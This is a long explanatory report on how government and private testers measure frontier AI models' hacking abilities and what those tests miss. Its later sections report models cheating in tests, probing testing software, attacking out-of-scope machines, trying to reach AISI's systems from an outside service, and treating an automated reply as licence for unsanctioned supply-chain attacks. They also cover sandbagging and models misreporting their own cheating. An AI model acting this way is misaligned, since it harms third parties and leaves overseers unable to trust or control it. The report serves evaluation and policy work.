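GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short, Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Even if AISI had counted that run as a failure, the exact confidence interval for its success rate would be 62% to almost 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time.

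Luck is very unlikely to explain the contrast with Sol. If Sol were as able as GPT-6.2 Astra and had made only two attempts, the chance that both failures among the 14 runs would be Sol's would be 1 in 91. With three attempts, it would be 1 in 455.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate on CyScenarioBench of 27% for Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, the rate rose from 0% to 100%. Zero Energy gives credit only for reaching the end, so its scoring may make a substantial improvement look total, as in the 32-step example. Still, both tests show that GPT-6 Astra is considerably better than its predecessor at attacks with many steps.

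AISI had not yet reported results for any other company's model on Zero Energy, so nobody can say how Mythos Preview would have done. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* still infers that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. This is plausible, because Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones and the Astra models solved it more reliably than Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones.

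The Astra models' methods may be more important than their success rate. AISI's technical report, which Help Net Security quotes, describes how the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. An agent can complete a planted route by recognising one familiar weakness after another, but the Astra models had to do some research.

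### How the range differs from a real company

The agents were supposed to start outside the company's protected systems, break into an internet-facing machine and work inwards from there. A misconfigured router in the range let them skip that first break-in, because they could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach the internal services directly. They still had no passwords. AISI calls this position "assumed compromise", the usual term for a test that starts after the intruder has got in.

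The error weakens the claim that the models defeated a hardened network, since they never had to get past its outer layer. But it doesn't explain the whole result, because Sol failed every time and the Astra models still had to get from an internal connection to an administrator's password with no known route between the two. The designers had also missed the error when they checked the range, and real companies make similar mistakes.

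The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also start after someone has gained access to the network, so none of the three results shows that a model can get into a company from outside by itself. For the attack on the wholesaler, they are evidence about what could happen after the clerk has typed her password into the fake page. The next version of Zero Energy will have one starting position outside the network and one inside, which should separate the skill of getting in from the skill of attacking from inside.

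Several other conditions made the range easier. AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well on the range's virtual machines, including Credential Guard, which shields stored login secrets from theft. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions.

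Other conditions made it harder. The range had no real users to deceive, and it lacked the forgotten accounts and ageing machines that build up in a working company. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download tools, and no person helped them. The NCSC has noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. It was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage accounts, and attacking those services takes partly different skills.

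The confidence intervals only describe how GPT-6.2 Astra would do in further attempts on the same network, with the same router error. Repeating the attempts can't show how a model would do on other networks, just as repeating AISI's six longest narrow tasks can't show how it would do on other tasks. Officials would learn more from five more networks with two attempts each than from another hundred attempts on Zero Energy, though at five months per network this would take much longer.

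AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reported. This is a reasonable description of the models' underlying ability, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. But the simulated network left out obstacles that many companies have, including people who respond to alarms, so 74%, the lower end of the interval, is not a minimum success rate against real companies.

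### What a successful attack costs

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 at OpenAI's public prices. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models succeeded every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in a little over a third of the time. Both cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

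The five hours reported in some headlines was the time of the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect. The median run used almost 30 times the token limit of AISI's time-horizon tests, so under that limit GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have scored zero on a range that it otherwise solves every time.

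When a model sometimes fails, an attacker also has to pay for the failures. The average cost per success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. If an attempt costs $168 and always succeeds, so does each success. If it succeeded only 30% of the time, as the first Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, each success would cost $560 on average. Even at 74%, the lower end of the interval for GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure would be only about $230. (These sums treat the median as an average, so they are approximate.)

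At such prices, the cost of running the model would hardly limit how many companies a ransomware group could attack. The group could also run several attacks at once. AISI must have done this when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, because the tests took place between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI, and 12 runs of this length would not fit into four days back to back.

However, the $168 doesn't cover most of what a real attack requires. The group would need a model without safeguards or a way past them, and a way into the wholesaler's network. It would have to avoid detection or finish before anyone watching the network could stop it, then collect the money and cover its tracks. The tokens for the part of the attack that the range simulates have become cheap, and other parts may now account for most of the expense.

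### When someone defends the network

AISI doesn't penalise actions on The Last Ones that would set off an alarm, so an agent can try a hundred wrong passwords and lose only tokens. In a company with a security team, the same behaviour might get the account locked within minutes. Defenders can also change the network while the intruder is exploring it, removing a path the intruder found an hour earlier. A plan that works on a passive range may therefore fail against active defenders, even if the model has all the technical skills it needs.

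Zero Energy is a limited test of this. Its endpoint protection could react automatically, but no security team read the alerts, and no person or other AI system responded to the intrusion. The NCSC warned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI had said in April that it intended to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. RAND also recommends tests with active defenders, partly because the best models may soon solve every range made up of passive, vulnerable systems.

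Researchers have begun to set AI attackers against AI defenders on the same simulated network. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by the security company Alias Robotics, describes one such experiment, in which an automated defender closed network ports and changed access rules during the attack. The company says the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, and that the defender stopped every attack in several military-grade configurations.

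According to a research account of what appears to be the same work, defenders reduced success *by* 0 to 55% compared with undefended networks. If an attacker succeeds 80% of the time on an undefended network, a fall *to* between 0% and 55% means that the defender always helps a lot, whereas a fall *by* 0 to 55 percentage points leaves the attacker with a success rate between 25% and 80%, so in some cases the defender makes no difference. Alias Robotics develops the software behind its defender, so the less flattering version is safer to rely on until someone else repeats the experiment.

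A company would also want to know how much such a defender disrupts its business, which the attackers' success rate doesn't measure. A defender that shuts down the wholesaler's ordering system at every suspicious connection might stop all intruders, but it would cause some of the same damage as the ransomware group. A fair test would have to include ordinary business traffic and count how often the defender interrupted it.

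Irregular tests evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, in a separate set of short tasks that also covers network attack and finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once, a total that covers all three skills. Solving a task at least once is a generous standard for evasion, since a single alarm can end an attack.

Speed could matter as much as stealth. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra gained a foothold in the wholesaler's network at 6 p.m. on a Friday and progressed as it did on Zero Energy. It would control the administrator's account by about 9:30 a.m. on Saturday in the median case, and before midnight on Friday in the fastest. GPT-6 Astra would typically need until early Sunday afternoon. The intrusion might set off dozens of alerts, but the agent would not need to evade detection if the firm's IT staff didn't read them until Monday.

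## Tests on real software and trials with people

The food wholesaler's remote-access server runs a product that thousands of other firms also use, so an agent that finds an unknown flaw in it has found a way into many of those firms. Success against such a product also leaves less doubt about whether the test was realistic than success on one of AISI's ranges does.

### New flaws as evidence

Finding a zero-day is strong evidence of a model's skill because nobody has written an account of the flaw that the model could have memorised. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including published accounts of old flaws, so a model that "finds" an old flaw may simply remember it. Testers can check a zero-day without a known answer by running the attack and seeing whether it gives access that it shouldn't.

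Models sometimes rely on flaws they have memorised. According to Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI once gave GPT-6 Astra a known browser flaw to exploit, and the model failed, then recalled a different known flaw and got in through that one. It is less clear how much memorisation inflates scores in general. *CyberGym* (2025), which introduced a benchmark built from known flaws in real software, found that memorisation made little difference to the results of that year's models.

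A model may rely partly on memory even when it finds a zero-day, because the flaw may closely resemble one fixed in another program years ago. But human researchers also find flaws by looking for familiar mistakes, and a flaw found this way is just as useful to an attacker.

### What a count of zero-days hides

Suppose an AI company announces that its model has reported 500 zero-days. The software's developers find that 150 reports are false alarms. The other 350 come from 120 flaws in the code, because a single flaw can make a program fail in several ways. The developers already knew about 30 of the flaws. Of the remaining 90, ten would let a stranger take over a machine. The company could truthfully say that its model had filed 500 reports, found 90 new flaws or found ten very serious ones.

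A count of zero-days does not reflect their severity, which varies a lot even among the few examples that a tester chooses to publish. Irregular describes, in general terms, three flaws that GPT-6 Astra found. One, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. Another, in a common browser, would not be enough for a full takeover, because an attacker would normally also have to defeat a layer of protection that the testers had switched off. The third, on an up-to-date phone, would let an app with permission to read text messages change or delete them.

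It is harder for outsiders to see how much people helped a model. OpenAI had experts supervise GPT-6 Astra's search for browser flaws but barred them from suggesting ideas or directing the investigation. This is a good rule, although people had still chosen the target and supplied the source code and research tools. The model could also run up to 64 subordinate agents. It produced a working attack in 29 hours. Investigators then noticed that the test version of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. If they had missed this, OpenAI would have reported a success against a weaker browser than the one people use. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version.

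Companies also choose which searches to publicise. Finding twenty zero-days would be remarkable if a company had searched 25 programs, but might mostly reflect how much it spent if it had searched 2,500. The count can also rise from one year to the next because the company searched more code, even if the model hasn't improved.

Outsiders can't easily check such claims at first, because a responsible finder keeps the details secret until the software's developers have fixed the flaw, which can take weeks or months. The developers are best placed to confirm a find, since they know whether the flaw is real and whether they had already heard of it. An official who receives an impressive total should ask how many separate flaws the developers have confirmed, how many programs the model searched and what the search cost.

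### ExploitBench

Counts of new flaws are also a poor way to compare two models, because different searches rarely cover the same code under the same conditions. A benchmark of known flaws makes the comparison fair, but the models may have memorised those flaws from their training data.

ExploitBench, which CAISI used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, is a benchmark of this kind. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to Epoch AI, all 41 were reported in 2024 or later and have since been repaired. The agent receives the flaw, the repair, and versions of the program from before and after the repair, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has to turn the flaw into a working attack with the program's usual protections switched on. AISI and CAISI used the same 41 tasks to assess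 the Chinese model Kimi K3.

ExploitBench gives agents credit for partial progress. An agent reaches the lowest level by getting the program to run the faulty code. To move up, it has to make the program crash, then gain limited control over the program's memory and, at the top level, run any code it chooses. In *ExploitBench* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, four of the nine agents tended to get stuck near the bottom and another four in the middle. Only Mythos Preview regularly reached the top level, in roughly 18 of the 21 cases where it had reached the level below.

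Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, then gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. CAISI's comparison also put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5. Bugcrowd, a security company where one of the benchmark's creators works, calls Mythos Preview's exploitation skills "comparable to a trained specialist". Outsiders have confirmed that the model is very good at exploiting flaws it has been given. Their checks can't confirm claims about how many unknown flaws it finds, because ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find flaws.

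OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with its safeguards off. The model had five attempts at each flaw, and the score counts everything it achieved in any of them. A model with a 50% chance of reaching the top level in one attempt would reach it at least once 87.5% of the time with three independent attempts, and about 97% with five. Anthropic's published runs used three attempts, so the two companies' scores are not directly comparable.

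The perfect score is also a weak basis for comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, because descriptions of some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. To address this, OpenAI built an internal test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Gooding reports that Astra did substantially better than Sol on this test while writing less text, and that it also found two unknown flaws. This is better evidence of improvement than the perfect score, although OpenAI both designed and marked the test.

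### FrontierCyber

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests AI agents on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The agent receives a goal that the testers can verify, such as running its own code on a specific system. Nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a route beforehand, so a task may be impossible. Some tasks require the agent to find a zero-day, but others let it exploit a known flaw in a realistic set-up, so the number of tasks solved is not the number of zero-days found.

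GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular groups the tasks by how difficult it expects them to be:

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 tasks | 15% | 38% |

Astra's lead is far too large to be luck, but the difficulty labels are less convincing. Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard tasks, and Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Predicting how hard an attack will be is difficult when nobody has carried it out before. The jump on easy tasks, from 14% to 63%, might therefore reflect how Irregular sorted the tasks as much as the kind of work Astra has improved at.

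The zero for elite tasks also gives limited reassurance, because there are only seven of them. A model that could solve 30% of all such tasks would fail all seven tasks in a random set about 8% of the time (0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08). Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its protections in place), but OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a hardened operating system in the company's own tests. That is one of the results that can put a model at the "Critical" level of OpenAI's risk scale. Both reports may be accurate, because the targets and conditions were different.

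Irregular has a stake in the results. It ran these tests with OpenAI, and Axios describes it as working closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments. Its report on Astra praises OpenAI's "commitment to testing and security" but doesn't say whether OpenAI paid for the work. A testing company needs AI developers to keep giving it early access, so it has a reason not to embarrass them. It also benefits if people believe that models are dangerous enough to need expensive tests. These incentives conflict, so it's hard to say which way they would bias the results. A government could reduce the problem by choosing some of the targets itself and repeating a sample of the successful attacks.

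### Measuring what a model adds to a person

All these tests measure what a model can do by itself. Officials also want to know a model's uplift, which is how much it would help people such as members of a ransomware group, who already have some skills and a search engine. The tests don't measure uplift because they don't show how well the same people would do without the model.

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. Suppose researchers recruit 160 computer science students who have never hacked anything. They randomly choose 80 to use an AI agent as well as the internet, while the other 80 have only the internet. Everyone then gets eight hours to take over the same practice network. Random assignment should give the two groups similar skills on average, so a large difference in results is probably due to the agent.

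The researchers need to choose the main outcome before the trial starts, or they could pick whichever measure shows the largest effect. The share of people who take over the network is the obvious choice. Researchers can also record how many stages each person completed, which is useful if hardly anyone finishes. Finishing time is harder to interpret, because the agent may raise a group's average time by helping weaker students finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed.

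If 20% of the internet-only group succeed and 40% of the group with the agent do, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of two. A rise from 1% to 2% is also a factor of two but would create far fewer capable attackers, so a report that the success rate doubled means little without the starting rate.

A trial with more participants can detect smaller effects. The table shows roughly how many people a trial needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. It assumes that 20% of people succeed without a model.

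| Success rate with the model | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 40 |
| 40% | 80 | 160 |
| 30% | 290 | 580 |

Many trials have been too small to detect anything but an enormous effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials on biological and other weapons, where researchers have used this method more often. In one of them, Anthropic tested eight people in a laboratory in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift. If researchers split eight people into two equal groups and count only success or failure, the result is statistically significant only when everyone with the model succeeds and everyone without it fails. Failing to find uplift in such a small trial is therefore almost no evidence that the model doesn't help. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 had 100 participants, half of them experts and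 half students. It found at most a mild effect, which was not statistically significant.

### What can distort a trial

Even when participants are assigned to groups at random, what happens during a trial can distort its result. People in the internet-only group may use an AI model anyway, perhaps without meaning to, since search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. This would make the uplift look smaller. Safeguards that block participants' requests would also make it look smaller, if the real concern is a criminal who has got around them. Inexperience with the tool matters too, because a student who first sees an agent on the morning of the trial will use it less well than a criminal who has practised for months.

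Developers can also update a model halfway through a trial, so that early and late participants use different products. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. They found that the solutions in use include test systems that track versions and shared libraries of standard tasks.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard built on four questions that social scientists ask of any experiment: whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether the model caused the difference, whether the tasks measure the ability being studied, and whether the result would hold for other people and settings. It also requires that outsiders be able to check and repeat the work. For hacking, the fourth question is probably the hardest to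 answer, because students who volunteer for a day differ from criminals who expect to be paid and can keep trying for weeks.

Choosing tasks for trials has become harder as agents have improved. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes agents that solve easy and medium competition tasks without human help. If researchers used such tasks in a trial, they would mainly learn whether participants were willing to let the agent work without interfering.

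People using AI models can get worse results than the models get alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on computer-based biology problems for up to 13 hours, with either several AI models or only the internet. The models helped a great deal, and the novices who had them beat experts on several tests. The comparison of weapons trials appears to list the same study, with 57 novices and accuracy about four times as high with the models as without. Yet the models working alone often beat the novices using them. A trial that compares only these two groups underestimates what a novice could achieve by handing over the whole job, so a hacking trial should include a third group of attempts in which the agent works alone.

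People may still be able to help agents with tasks that agents do badly. In Irregular's short tests of whether models could avoid detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%, although Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. An experienced intruder who knows what sets off alarms might therefore make Astra much more dangerous. Testing this would require skilled participants, who are scarce and expensive.

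### The evidence on hacking

In 2024, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model made people better at hacking, as part of its CyberSecEval 3 tests. It recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security. They first attempted a practice attack with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3. Meta found no significant improvement for either the experts or the novices. But everyone used the model second, so practice, tiredness or a difference between the two attacks could have hidden or created an effect. Llama 3 also only answered questions in a chat window, whereas a novice today can give the whole attack to an agent.

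Later studies of people using AI to hack are weaker tests of uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows essentially one novice, who began using an AI hacking tool at the end of 2024. It can show where a beginner gets stuck, but not how much AI helps beginners on average. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) analyses data from a real hacking competition, including records of how participants worked with their models. Unlike the final answers, these records help show whether the person or the model did the work. But participants chose how much to leave to the model, and the strongest hackers may have chosen differently from the rest.

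No randomised trial of hacking with a 2026 model appears to have been published. AISI's tests show that such a model can take over a simulated network alone, so a novice who can obtain one without safeguards may need very little skill for that part of an attack. Nobody has measured how many novices could manage the other parts, such as getting the model into a real company's network and noticing when it has gone wrong. It is also unknown whether experts gain more than novices. If they do, the main danger may be existing criminal groups attacking many more companies, rather than many new people becoming attackers.

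The US government has begun working on standards for such trials. Smith reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that its earlier draft guidance, from the start of 2026, was about automated benchmarks, which are poorly suited to questions about people working with a model. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI released a separate draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It is an initial public draft, so its recommendations may change, and CAISSI is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

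## Why a test result can be too low or too high

A hacking score depends on the testers' choices as well as on the model, and those choices can raise or lower it. Whether a score is too low or too high also depends on what an official wants to learn from it. For example, when AISI tests a model with its safeguards off, the score is a fair measure of the model's skill but overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

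### Scores that understate a model's skill

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability, and it can fail for mundane reasons. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of agents at work that found refusals and faults in tool use. An automatic scorer may count either as a lack of skill.

Simple scaffolds lower scores too. In late 2024, better scaffolds produced a gain of almost 40% on software repair, but there is no such figure for hacking. When AISI and Irregular tested larger budgets, they let agents condense the history of a long attempt so that the agents could keep working, but AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

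There is better evidence that a small token limit can make a result too low. Raising the limit increased AISI's estimate of the frontier time horizon from about 2 hours to 14, and no model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work. An intruder finds out immediately whether a password works, which may be why hacking scores keep rising with more tokens. On HealthBench, a test of health-related answers, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit.

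Testers also distort comparisons between models when they work harder to draw out the abilities of some than of others. AISI accepts that its tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because nobody had tuned them for the tests, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Even when testers find a set-up that raises a model's score, they can't show that it is the best one, and a criminal group that spends months on one kind of target may find a better one.

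Even a thorough test covers only the version of the model that the testers had. AISI's April result for Mythos Preview on the Cooling Tower range was out of date within a month, because a newer checkpoint could finish the range.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may be able to detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In April 2026, AISI described running an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

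A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly in it, which is known as sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting this. No government appears to have published a hacking test in which a frontier model held back on purpose, so the size of this error is unknown. Sandbagging can only make a result too low, because a model can't fake taking over a network. It therefore casts no doubt on GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy, but a low score may understate a model's ability, since a deliberate failure can leave much the same record as a genuine one.

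### Remembered answers and faulty tasks

If a model's training data included the test tasks or their solutions, its score will be too high. Researchers call this contamination. The evidence on how much it affects hacking tests is mixed. Memorisation made little difference on CyberGym, but GPT-6 Astra got into one browser by recalling a known flaw.

OpenAI addressed this by testing Astra on flaws published after its training data ended. This works well for one model, but the flaws may be in the training data of the next. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes another approach, keeping the tasks private and designing them not to overlap with public challenges. But testing a closed model usually means sending the task to the developer's computers, so the task stays private only if the developer doesn't train on it. A new task may also depend on a technique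 the model already learned in training.

Faults in the tasks can raise or lower a score. The router error in Zero Energy let the Astra models skip a break-in, which made their success look more complete than it was. An impossible task lowers the score. If one of AISI's eight expert-level tasks had no solution, even a perfect model would score only 87.5%.

AISI once accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model kept looking for another way to succeed, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

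### How to score a cheat

AISI considers a model to be cheating when it tries a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI checked for this tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, so AISI thinks the details of a model's training affect cheating more than its skill does.

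Testers can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore uses an automated monitor to find cheating and has people review the records behind its published capability results. As far as AISI knows, no successful cheat has inflated those results, but it could have missed some.

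Once testers have caught a cheat, they still have to decide what it is worth. METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR worked out the horizon in three ways:

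| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it without cheating three times, cheats five times and fails twice. Its success rate is 30% if the testers count the cheats as failures, 80% if they count them as successes, and 60% (three out of five) if they discard them.

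METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, probably understates Sol's skill, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting the cheats as successes is worse, since it gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the horizon. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

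Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure is about 24 times as long as the lowest. That gap equals about 19 months of progress at the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated for software tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

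When a model cheats on a hacking test, the cheating can itself show the skill that worries officials. For example, a model might fail to break into the practice web server but break into the machine that marks the test. Recording this as either a solved task or only a failure would be misleading, so testers should report such cases separately.

### Undefended targets and missing safeguards

A model can score high without cheating and still be less dangerous than its score suggests, because most tests leave out the people who would try to stop it. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

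Irregular reports that, on its short tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks but in only 52% of attempts at avoiding detection. If an attack consisted of one task of each kind, Astra would succeed about half the time, which gives a rough idea of how much detection could matter. A real intruder would have to stay hidden through many steps, or finish before anyone reacted.

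A test without safeguards overstates the danger from some attackers more than from others. A curious customer who gives up after the first refusal can do far less than the model did in the test. A ransomware group that gets past the safeguards, as AISI did with every system it tested, could use the model's full capability, at least until the developer notices and closes the group's account.

### What a model does without being asked

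In a capability test, the model has instructions to attack its target. In September 2026, AISI published a test of tendency, which measured how often models attacked someone without permission. It covered supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder corrupts software that the real target depends on, such as a component of the wholesaler's remote-access server.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave each model a hacking challenge with a specified target. Everything the model encountered was simulated. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the result of every command and played the outside software developers. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts at the challenge, all of which had failed. The summary suggested next steps, none of which was a supply-chain attack. The researchers used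 an AI model to write 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced fewer scenarios. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do it in ordinary use.

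The difference between Astra and Sol may partly reflect skill as well as tendency. Before an agent could deliver its code, it had to create a false account, which often meant solving a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs, and many runs ended there. A more skilful model will get past this stage more often, and so complete more attacks, even if it is no more inclined to start one. Some runs also used up their budget at this stage, so Souly and colleagues treat their figures for these scenarios as lower bounds.

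The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early tests, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. An operator can therefore prevent most, but not all, of these attacks with clearer instructions.

Astra asked its operator for permission in 82% of runs in the ten scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The only reply Astra got was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. An operator who answered "no" might have stopped many of the attacks, although the test can't show how many.

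Evaluation awareness also complicates these results. Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. If it would have left real people alone, the measured rate is too high. But its stated reasons may not be its real ones. It once dismissed a file's digital fingerprint as fake for having 63 characters, when the fingerprint had 64, and it sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Models have also gone out of scope on the real internet. In AISI's July incident, Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs and Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 9 of 43, according to AISI's published counts.

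A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave better than usual, so the measured rate of misbehavior would be too low. In earlier work on sabotage, AISI warned that sophisticated models might misbehave only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch them.

OpenAI ranks the two models the other way round. It says Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, and describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. The two findings about Astra don't necessarily conflict, because an agent probably has less reason to stray during routine coding than in a hacking challenge it has repeatedly failed. Both companies' models might behave differently again in other settings.

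### A floor or an exaggeration

AISI treats its test results as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities. After Zero Energy, it said that the Astra models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it had reported, according to Engadget. It had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, which proved too low an expectation. Weak elicitation, small budgets, simple scaffolds, later checkpoints and possible sandbagging are all reasons a result may be too low.

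Test scores may also exaggerate the real danger. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against taking Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, Infosecurity Magazine reports, mainly because of undefended targets and missing safeguards. A score can be a lower bound on a model's skill and still overstate the chance that a real attack succeeds.

Contamination and undetected cheating are a bigger problem for AISI's reading of scores as a floor, because they can make a score too high even as a measure of skill. That reading is fairly strong for Zero Energy, where the agents had no internet access and no known route to remember. It is weaker for GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, where contamination is possible.

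A model's failure at a task is weaker evidence of its abilities than a success. Testers can read the record of a success to check that the model didn't cheat, and a single sound success proves that it can do the task. However many times a model fails, it might still succeed with a larger budget or a better scaffold. A government therefore needs much more thorough elicitation to argue from low hacking scores that a model is safe to release than to show that a model is dangerous.

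## How soon open-weight models catch up

The most capable models in AISI's hacking tests have always been closed, so people can use them only through a service the developer controls. Eventually someone releases an open-weight model with similar skills, which anyone can download. AISI describes the months in between as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same capability without the safeguards.

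### What a developer loses after release

If the group attacking the food wholesaler uses a closed model, each request goes to the developer's computers, so the developer can try to spot the attack and close the account. An open-weight model is a set of files. Once the group has copied them to its own machines, it can run the model there, and the developer can't read the requests, block them or recall the files. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no requests to Z.ai, so Z.ai's records would not have shown the test.

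CAISI needed data-centre chips for this, so a criminal group would probably have to rent some or use a company that hosts the model. Such a company may keep records, but the group can choose a host that doesn't.

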